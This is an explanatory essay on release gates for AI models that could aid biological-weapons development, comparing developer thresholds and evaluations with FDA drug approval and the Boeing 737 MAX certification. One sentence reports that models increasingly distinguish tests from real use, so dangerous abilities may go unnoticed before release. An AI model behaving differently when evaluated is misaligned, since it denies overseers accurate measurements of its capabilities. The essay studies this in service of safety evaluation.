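# Release gates for frontier AI models that could help make biological weapons

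## What a release gate is, and what it means to flag a model for biological misuse

A release gate is a point in a product's development that it may not pass until someone has run specified tests and an authorized person or body has judged the results. Regulators use such gates for new medicines and aircraft. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have set up their own gates, and one danger they test for is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

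Most of these models are large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and carry out long tasks with software tools. A model that can help plan a vaccine study draws on knowledge that a weapon-maker would also want. OpenAI concedes in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that skills such as reasoning over biological data and guiding experiments could serve both. Biologists call this dual use and have argued about it for decades. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues draw on that history in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* to argue that developers should test for dangerous biological abilities before release. They say testing should start with abilities that could lead to pandemics, so that it doesn't hinder the rest of biology.

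### The six parts of a gate

The word "gate" comes from business management. Robert Cooper, who studied how companies develop new products, described a "stage-gate" process in which a project moves through stages of work, and managers decide at the gate between each stage and the next whether to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

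To know what a gate will do, one needs the answers to six questions.

1. What triggers it? For a medicine this is a request to sell; for an AI model it may be a training run that yields a much more capable system.
2. Which evaluations must someone run? A named evaluation is one that the rules fix in advance as a condition of the decision, so that nobody can choose the tests after seeing how they come out.
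3. What is the pass criterion, the result that lets the product through?
4. Who decides, and who can overrule them?
5. Which outcomes are possible? The usual ones are release, conditional release (to some users only, or with added safeguards), a hold until better evidence or a repair arrives, and a stop.
6. What reopens the decision after release?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that nine define levels of model ability that call for new safeguards, nine set out when evaluations take place, and nine give conditions for halting a release. All twelve address accountability in some way.

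A policy can include a clause that is weak. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34% and the median was 18%. Pass criteria were weak because companies wrote of "severe" harm or "acceptable" risk without giving a measurable condition. It was often unclear who had the final say or a veto, and phrases like "may consider" left even a pause to the company's discretion. The scores rate written commitments, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. Both comparisons also predate the completely rewritten policy that Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, put into effect in February 2026. Still, if a policy includes tests but states no pass criterion, outsiders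 cannot predict what the company will do with a bad result.

### Who loses when the result is unclear

Test results are often ambiguous, and the decision then depends on whether the burden of proof falls on those who say the product is safe or those who say it is dangerous. The side with the burden loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

In an invented example, a developer tests how much its model helps beginners plan a demanding but harmless laboratory task. Before the trial, it decides that a gain of 25 percentage points would be dangerous. It gives the model to 20 people and gives another 20 only a search engine. Nine people in the first group succeed and six in the second, a gain of 15 points. With groups this small, chance strongly affects the result, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 45.

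The same trial results can lead a developer to release a model or hold it back, depending on the rule. Suppose a trial neither shows a gain of at least 25 points nor rules one out. A developer whose rule is to release the model unless the trial shows such a gain would release it, while a developer whose rule is to hold the model back until the trial rules out such a gain would not.

If the true gain is 35 points, the permissive rule has produced a false pass, meaning the developer releases a model it should have stopped. If the true gain is 5 points, the strict rule has produced a false hold, meaning the developer stops a model it should have released. The developer can't determine from this trial which gain is the true one, but a bigger trial might settle it. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin shrinks to between about 6 and 24 points, and both rules lead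 to release. But a trial ten times the size takes more money and time, and somebody must decide whether to hold the model in the meantime, which again raises the question of who bears the burden of proof.

With biological weapons, there is a clear reason to fear false passes more than false holds. Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms could be irreversible, which would prevent society from learning through a series of smaller accidents, as aviation did. False holds also do harm, though it is harder to see, because patients miss out on research that the model could have sped up. Governments face a similar choice, which the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

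### What a biological flag is

A developer flags a model for biological misuse when it concludes, or cannot rule out, that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Such a threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos 5 in its June 2026 system card, the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. It found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model crosses the lower of its two thresholds, so it treated Mythos 5 as having crossed it.

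A developer can still release a flagged model. Once a model is flagged, the question shifts from what it can do to whether its safeguards are good enough, so a developer that already has safeguards running loses little by flagging it. In such cases Anthropic allows itself to examine in less detail whether the model crosses the threshold, reasoning that less depends on the answer. That saves effort, but if the safeguards later fail, the company will have a poorer measurement of the capabilities they were meant to block.

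Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has High and Critical.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, less skilled people | CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and to deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | High: the model gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
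| Novel weapons | CB-2: the model can stand in for the scarce experts who are now the main barrier, so that a well-resourced team need not recruit one of a few world-leading specialists | Critical: the model can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, with laboratory tools attached, can complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |

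OpenAI's document sets out the consequences most clearly. A High model needs strong security and safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes its thresholds more loosely, as points that "would call for heightened mitigations", and includes them in its recommendations for the whole industry.

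The lower thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in general use, so a model's measured uplift doesn't shrink because a rival already offers the same help. Anthropic's definition of CB-1 doesn't specify a year. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

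The two companies set their upper thresholds differently. Anthropic's CB-2 depends on whether a model can replace experts, so a model that makes an expert team much faster stays below it if the team still needs its experts. Whether such a model "enables" an expert in OpenAI's sense depends on how one reads that word. Anthropic's 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, set the upper threshold at substantial uplift to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and "substantially accelerating existing processes" was one way to reach it. Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold on 26 May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely. Weeks later, it judged that Mythos 5 could probably accelerate expert teams but fell short of CB-2. It is far from clear that the model would have fallen short of the 2025 threshold.

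The definitions may change again. Anthropic still used both thresholds in September 2026, when it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the whole framework in August 2026, after a model came near its Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

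### The evidence behind a flag

Developers use four main kinds of biological evaluation. With a question set, they ask the model expert-level questions, some about images, and score the answers automatically. In an agent task, they give the model software tools and a long assignment, and measure how much of it the model completes. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards, and rate what they obtain. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, preferably assigned at random.

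Testers do much of this work on a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals, because they learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer.

The four kinds differ in how much effort they take and how directly they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon. A question set is easy to repeat on every new version, but a good score is only indirect evidence that the model could help someone make a working weapon. An uplift trial tests this more directly, but it is slow and usually small. In one of Anthropic's trials for Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates had the model and three had only the internet. The invented trial above had 40 people, four times as many, and still could not settle the question. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

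### Why misuse is harder to test for than accident

A medicine that harms one patient in a thousand during a large, well-run trial will probably harm similar patients at about the same rate afterwards, because their bodies don't change in response to the trial. Tests of protections against misuse don't predict later failures in the same way. For example, a classifier is a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. If it catches 999 of 1,000 test requests, a determined person's chance of getting past it is not one in a thousand, because that person will keep trying until something works.

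In September 2026 Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. The users had tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic could not always tell it from legitimate medical research, and blocked it without waiting for certainty. This applies the same strict burden of proof to individual users, and some of the people it stops may be working on vaccines. The account is Anthropic's own and names no scientist, institution or country in its main example, so outsiders cannot check how well the company distinguished weapons work from legitimate research.

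Because an adversary has to get past the safeguards, a release gate for misuse has to cover the safeguards as well as the model. Anthropic released the model underlying Mythos 5 in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that route requests for advanced biological research to a less capable model. The company set up trusted access for the biological abilities of Mythos 5 itself, which means that only vetted users can use them. Factors outside the developer's control also matter. OpenAI notes that getting access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier to would-be attackers, though not an absolute one.

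A pass can also become outdated. Stelling and colleagues observe that new methods of attack, or better software around a model, can make old safeguards inadequate even if the model itself hasn't changed. A model protected by a classifier can therefore become more dangerous overnight, whereas a newly published idea doesn't make an existing aircraft design less airworthy.

How much a developer can do about that depends on where the model runs. With closed weights, the developer keeps the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, on servers it controls. Users send requests and get answers, and the developer can add a classifier, ban an account or withdraw the model. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run the model on their own machines and modify it, out of reach of the developer's classifiers and account checks. A gate for an open-weight model therefore has to assess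 what the model can do once someone has removed its protections. A thief who copies closed weights can run and modify the model in the same way. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR compared include measures to secure the weights.

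## Medicines: approval by the US Food and Drug Administration

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe and effective and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) traces this rule back to a 1906 law that let the government act against a drug only once it was on sale. Congress added a safety review before sale in 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Part of the burden of proof still lay with the FDA, because a company could start selling if officials didn't object in time. A 1962 amendment shifted that burden to companies, which have since needed the FDA's explicit approval and have had to show that a drug is effective as well as safe.

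### From the first human trial to the decision

The first gate comes before anyone takes the drug. The company sends the FDA its animal results, manufacturing details and a trial plan, and officials have 30 days to look for unacceptable risks. The trial may then begin unless they put it on hold, provided that an ethics committee has also agreed. At this gate, the company still doesn't need a reply from the FDA to proceed. That rule is easier to defend for an early trial, which exposes a few dozen closely watched volunteers, than for approval, which exposes everyone who is prescribed the drug.

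Three phases of trials follow. In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, calculated how many drug programmes got through each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Usual participants | What the stage asks | Share that moved on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy | Is the drug poisonous, and at what dose? | 52% |
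| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Are there signs that it works, and what are the common side effects? | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Does it beat a placebo or the existing treatment, and what rarer harms appear? | 58% |
| Application | None | Do the benefits outweigh the risks for the proposed use? | 91% |

Multiplying these shares gives an approval rate of about 8% for programmes that enter phase 1. Wong, Siah and Lo put the rate at 13.8% in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (2019), using data from an earlier period and a different way of filling gaps in the records. By either estimate, most candidates fail, usually in a trial long before the FDA makes its final decision. Carpenter and Ezell therefore see the experiments that companies must run before that decision as the main cost of drug regulation. They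 add that the regulator demands more evidence than companies would want for themselves, so companies test more.

Before a phase 3 trial starts, the company names a primary endpoint, the one result that will decide whether the trial succeeded, such as survival after two years, and writes down how it will analyse the data. Otherwise, it could try many measures and choose among them afterwards. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of seeming to work on any one measure, it has a 64% chance of seeming to work on at least one of 20 independent measures.

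A statistical plan only helps if the company and the FDA agree on which plan to use. In July 2026 an FDA advisory committee considered Capricor's cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. According to BioSpace's *Capricor, Replimune reviews signal FDA’s return to reliability*, the agency and the company disagreed at the meeting about which statistical plan to review and which endpoint mattered. Capricor's chief executive had believed that the agency supported the company's plans. The committee voted 9–3 against approval.

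When the trials are done, the company applies for permission to sell the drug. It must submit reports on all its studies, including any from abroad, along with the proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review, and can refuse one that is incomplete. If it accepts, each part goes to specialists, such as a physician and a statistician for the clinical data and a pharmacologist for the animal studies. Inspectors also visit the factories. The FDA allows six to ten months for this work.

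For difficult cases, the agency can call an advisory committee of outside experts. FDA's *The New Drug Approval Process*, a set of slides for applicants, lists reasons for doing so, including major safety concerns and doubt about whether a statistically significant difference matters to patients. The committee discusses the evidence in public and usually votes, but Business Insider notes that the FDA does not have to follow its advice. Officials then either approve the drug or send a "complete response letter" explaining why they have not. The company can address the problems and apply again, so a refusal is often temporary.

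### Review deadlines and later safety problems

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and left the target for priority drugs at six months, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The agency is not legally required to meet the dates, but it promises to do so for 90% of new drugs.

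In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, the medical student Evan Zucker and the physician Jerry Avorn examined how the deadlines affected safety. They collected approval times for new drugs since 1950 and found that, once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

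They reported the differences as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups. The ratio was 5.5 for withdrawal from the market on safety grounds (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). It was 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) for a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, and 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) for a manufacturer's decision to discontinue at least one form of the drug.

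If 2% of other drugs had to be withdrawn from the market, an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before a deadline. The ends of the confidence interval would imply rates of 2.6% and 36%. Because withdrawals are rare, a few more or fewer cases, or a few drugs placed in the wrong group, would change the estimate a lot.

FDA staff criticized the study on that point in a letter to the journal, arguing that the authors had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's own records did not support the link. The authors published corrected figures and stood by their conclusion, so the ratios above are best read as first estimates. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more withdrawals and severe warnings among drugs that won approval just before a deadline. The direction of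 the effect is therefore more credible than its size. Haste is only one possible cause, because drugs were not assigned to approval dates at random, and reviewers may take until the deadline over drugs that were riskier to begin with.

### Aducanumab

In the deadline study, FDA reviewers had less time to apply the same pass criterion. The agency changed the basis for approving aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, late in the review.

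Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two phase 3 trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. It then analysed a fuller set of data and found that, in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo. The drug had shown no benefit in the other trial, but Biogen still applied for approval.

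In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, given the other evidence. Nobody voted yes, ten members voted no and one was uncertain. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021, by a route it had not asked the committee to consider.

That route was accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992. It lets a company rely on a surrogate endpoint, which FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions* describes as a laboratory finding or physical sign that is likely to predict a benefit but does not measure it directly. The company must keep testing after approval, and the FDA can withdraw the drug more easily than usual if the benefit does not appear. For aducanumab, the surrogate was the fall in amyloid, which both trials had shown clearly. It was uncertain whether less amyloid meant slower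 decline, but the risks were clear. Brain scans showed swelling or small bleeds in about 40% of patients on the high dose.

Three committee members resigned over the decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid for the drug only within clinical trials, so few patients got it. In December 2022, staff of two committees of the House of Representatives called the approval process "rife with irregularities" and criticised the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen. The FDA had given the company about nine years to finish a confirmatory trial. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would end the trial and stop selling the drug, and said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

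It is therefore still unknown whether aducanumab was a false pass. A similar antibody, lecanemab, later slowed decline by 27% compared with a placebo in a large trial, which suggests that amyloid has some value as a surrogate. But conditional release depends on someone finishing the tests, and Biogen had little reason to finish them once it expected little income from the drug. Companies are often slow even with drugs that sell. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research. At the end of 2022, Congress responded to such problems by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

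### The cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA have long argued that its delays also cause deaths. A patient injured by a bad drug can sue or testify to Congress, while the relatives of someone who died waiting for a good drug may never learn that it existed. Officials therefore hear more about the harmful drugs they approved than about the good ones they delayed.

The most useful estimate comes from *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), in which Philipson, Berndt and colleagues examined the same deadlines that Carpenter and his co-authors studied. They calculated that faster reviews had produced gains for patients and companies worth $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn by companies for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. The lowest estimate of the benefit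 was therefore 2.5 times the highest estimate of the harm.

The estimate's weak point is how it converts money into years of life. The economists inferred the value of the drugs from what buyers paid, then divided the total by about $100,000 for each year of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. Buyers can pay a lot for a drug that does little, especially when an insurer covers it, and the estimate would count such a drug as a benefit. The estimate also concerns faster reviews of drugs that companies had already fully tested, so it doesn't support dropping the trials, without which neither side could tell good drugs from bad.

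By convention, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be to minimize the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones, given how deadly each disease is. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and has few treatments, the result is 24% to 28%, so the convention is far too strict. For prostate cancer, it is 1.2% to 1.5%, so the convention is slightly too lax. These results depend on the harm assigned to each error, which is much easier to estimate for a cancer than for a pandemic that has never happened.

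### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA recently moved towards faster approvals, then partly reversed course. In February 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced that one pivotal trial, backed by confirming evidence, would normally be enough for approval. BioPharma Dive reported that they wanted to end a "two-trial dogma" dating from the 1960s. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out that the law had not strictly required two trials since 1997. Practice had also changed. From 2017, approvals were most often based on a single study, according to *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026).

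Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 drugs reach their final test and half of them work. Each trial passes 2.5% of useless drugs and 90% of working ones. With one trial each, about 450 working drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones get through. If each drug must pass two trials, about 405 working drugs get through and probably no useless ones. The second trial stops about a dozen useless drugs (false passes) but also 45 working ones (false holds), and it takes more time. Whether to require it depends on how much harm a useless drug does and how well the "confirming evidence" can replace a second trial.

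Makary and Prasad announced the new default in a journal article, and former senior officials raised concerns about how they had developed it, according to *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the two had predicted a surge in drug development without citing evidence. Both men left the agency in the spring. By July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was retreating from policies that Makary had issued in journal articles, according to the headline of RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles*. Companies that had planned around a single trial therefore had reason to check whether the new default still applied.

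Makary's priority vouchers went further. From June 2025 the agency offered them for products that matched national priorities, promising a review in one or two months instead of the typical 10 to 12, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. A council of political appointees oversaw the reviews. In November 2026 BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report that the agency had quietly shelved the scheme, though the FDA said work was continuing. Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 had been approved. It is too early to tell whether the fast reviews let through more unsafe drugs, since safety problems can take years to surface. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported that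 the agency also seemed to have stopped publishing its refusal letters, which outsiders could use to see why drugs had failed.

There is also pressure to speed up the first gate. In September the FDA (2026) announced a pilot in which reviewers look at parts of an application for human trials as they arrive, before the 30-day review period starts. The agency gave faster trials in China and Australia as one reason.

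The pass criterion has changed for individual companies when the people in charge changed. Makary and Prasad had insisted that uniQure run a new trial with sham surgery before it applied for approval of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Under Prasad's successor, the agency decided without a new trial that the existing data were enough to review, according to BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*. Even when a regulator has decades of practice and a fixed legal standard, its decisions depend a good deal on the judgment of whoever is in office.

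### How far the model fits frontier AI

The psychologist Gary Marcus asked the US Congress for an FDA-like regime for AI in 2023, and the US proposals of 2026 to vet AI models before release have revived the comparison. Carpenter and Ezell argue that most people who make this comparison leave it vague. They define the FDA's method as approval regulation, in which a regulator requires tests and can veto the next step based on the results. Each power strengthens the other, because companies take the required tests seriously when a veto depends on them.

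Some conditions for such a regime exist in AI. Only a few companies build the most capable models, and training them takes so much computing power that a regulator could probably detect a large training run. Drug companies try to stay on good terms with the FDA because their profits depend on getting the next drug approved. AI developers that release several models a year would have a similar motive.

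An AI model is harder to define as a product than a drug is. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so researchers can pool the experience of thousands of patients. But anyone with access to a model's parameters can retrain it, and other companies can build it into software that gives it new abilities. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product and whether old test results still apply to it. Models can also be dangerous before release. A drug that fails its trials and is never sold endangers almost nobody, whereas a thief can run a model that its developer decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval would have to come before a large training run.

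Carpenter and Ezell are more worried about harms that nobody can measure or has yet imagined. Toxicologists know that many drugs damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and how often it leads to a transplant or death. For AI, regulators may be able to list a harm but not estimate its probability, and they may not have thought of some harms. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

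This objection applies only in part to a model flagged for biological risk, because developers have already identified the harm and written thresholds for it. But they have no equivalent of the phase 3 trial, because nobody can let people attempt real attacks and count the successes. Success at a harmless task in an uplift trial is a surrogate endpoint, as the fall in amyloid was for aducanumab, and no confirmatory trial can follow. A developer that relies on it has to argue from other evidence that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one.

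Drugs and AI models also differ in who bears the risk. A drug's side effects fall mostly on the people who take it, who also stand to gain from it. If someone used a model to start an epidemic, it would reach people who had never used the model, including people in countries whose regulators had refused it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that common rules across countries would matter far more for AI than for drugs, since developers could move to places with looser rules. Drug regulation gives some hope, because European countries long had weaker standards than the United States but moved towards the stricter US ones.

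Carpenter and Ezell do not think these obstacles are permanent. Drug regulators also began with weak powers and crude tests, and improved both over most of a century. But disasters often prompted those improvements, such as the poisonings before the 1938 law and the birth defects from the sedative thalidomide before the 1962 amendment. Like Stelling and colleagues, Carpenter and Ezell worry that regulators might not be able to learn this way from the worst harms from AI.

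## Aircraft: certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

FDA officials had the trial data on aducanumab but disagreed about what it showed. By contrast, many of the officials responsible for approving the Boeing 737 MAX did not know how a new piece of its flight-control software worked when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, approved the aircraft in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

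Two inquiries examined the approval in detail. For the first, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The second was an 18-month congressional investigation, which ended with the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). That report, written by Democratic staff, is much harsher in tone, but the two inquiries largely agree about the software.

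### How the FAA approves a design

An airliner needs a type certificate for its design, a production approval for the factory, and an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft. The type certificate is the release gate for the design, and the manufacturer must prove that the design qualifies.

The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on the certification basis, the list of requirements that the design must meet. For a new design, these are normally the safety rules in force on the day of the application. The FAA can add special conditions for features that the rules did not foresee, and can grant exemptions. The two then agree on the means of compliance, which is how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each requirement. Depending on the requirement, this may be a calculation, a laboratory test, a simulator session or a flight. The manufacturer does this work and submits the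 results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft to check them before the agency issues the certificate.

The pass criterion for a system such as the flight controls depends on how bad a failure would be. Under FAA guidance, a "major" failure, which adds significantly to the crew's workload or cuts into safety margins, may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one no more than about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" failure, which would probably destroy the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion hours, and no single fault may cause it. For a hypothetical fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, these limits allow 150 major failures a year and one catastrophic failure in 67 years. Engineers who classify a failure as major rather than hazardous or catastrophic are therefore also deciding that the system needs less testing and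 backup equipment.

A separate group of FAA specialists decides what pilots must learn before they fly a new model. The lightest requirement is self-study, the next (Level B) is a computer course, and the heaviest is practice in a full simulator or the aircraft itself. These specialists also need to understand the design, but engineers outside their group assess it.

### Findings by the manufacturer's own employees

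The manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The FAA authorizes some companies to do certification work on its behalf, and describes Boeing's unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company (FAA, 2026). A unit member's finding that a design meets a requirement has the same force as one by an FAA engineer.

The FAA delegates because a modern airliner needs thousands of such findings, many of them routine, and manufacturers employ far more specialists than the government does. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation is also supposed to free FAA engineers to focus on the new or dangerous parts of a design, but they learn which parts those are mostly from the manufacturer.

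The employees in the unit judge their own employer's work, which puts them in an awkward position. The House committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of respondents perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) noted that the Joint Authorities Technical Review also found signs of such pressure on the MAX programme.

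### New engines for a 1967 design

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with engines expected to burn about 15% less fuel. Boeing had been considering a new small airliner. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead, because a new design would have reached airlines years after the A320neo.

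The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing certificate rather than seek a new one. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of a design, and the parts they affect, meet current requirements. It can use older requirements where the change is not significant, where a part is unaffected, or where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA therefore certified the MAX under a mix of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied.

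A good argument for this approach is that a part that has flown safely for decades comes with more evidence than any test programme could produce for a replacement. But that evidence comes from the old combination of parts, and the MAX combined old parts with new engines and software.

Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need only a Level B computer course to switch to the MAX. Simulator sessions cost airlines money and take pilots off the schedule, so requiring them would have weakened the case for buying the MAX over the A320neo. The House committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Any new feature that pilots might need to practise could therefore cost Boeing money.

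### How MCAS changed after its first assessment

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the nose, and the controls felt lighter than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air.

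Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, so engineers extended MCAS to cover that case. The panel said this changed MCAS from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

| | As first assessed | As certified in 2017 | As redesigned by 2020 |
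|---|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | Tight turns at high speed | Also near a stall at low speed | Also near a stall at low speed |
| What sets it off | A high angle of attack together with strong acceleration forces | A high reading from one angle-of-attack sensor | High readings from two sensors that agree |
| What it can do | Move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees | Move it by up to 2.5 degrees, and do so again and again | Act once for each event, with too little force to overpower the pilots |

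Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard. Its engineers reviewed the 2016 changes, concluded that the hazard was no worse, and did not redo the full safety assessment. The panel found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" in the documents it submitted (Shepardson and Freed, 2019, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*).

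The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would react within a few seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Later simulator tests also made the pilots' task too easy, because Boeing triggered MCAS without the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the rules would have prohibited a design in which one faulty sensor could cause it.

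The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the new version of MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the specialists who set pilot training did not. By then the FAA had handed most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing's unit, including the work that covered MCAS. Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports that the project also had too few FAA specialists. The international panel concluded that the agency knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plan for testing it was adequate.

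Some of this was deliberate. The House committee found minutes from 2013 in which Boeing staff proposed presenting MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and training. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA's training specialists to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists. According to the settlement, the chief technical pilot learned of the low-speed version only in November 2016 and did not correct what he had told the FAA. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

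For months, the Boeing employee who explained MCAS to the regulator was describing a version that no longer existed. The House committee also found that the chief project engineer had approved the software without fully understanding it. More honesty would have helped, but Boeing's employees couldn't disclose changes they didn't know about.

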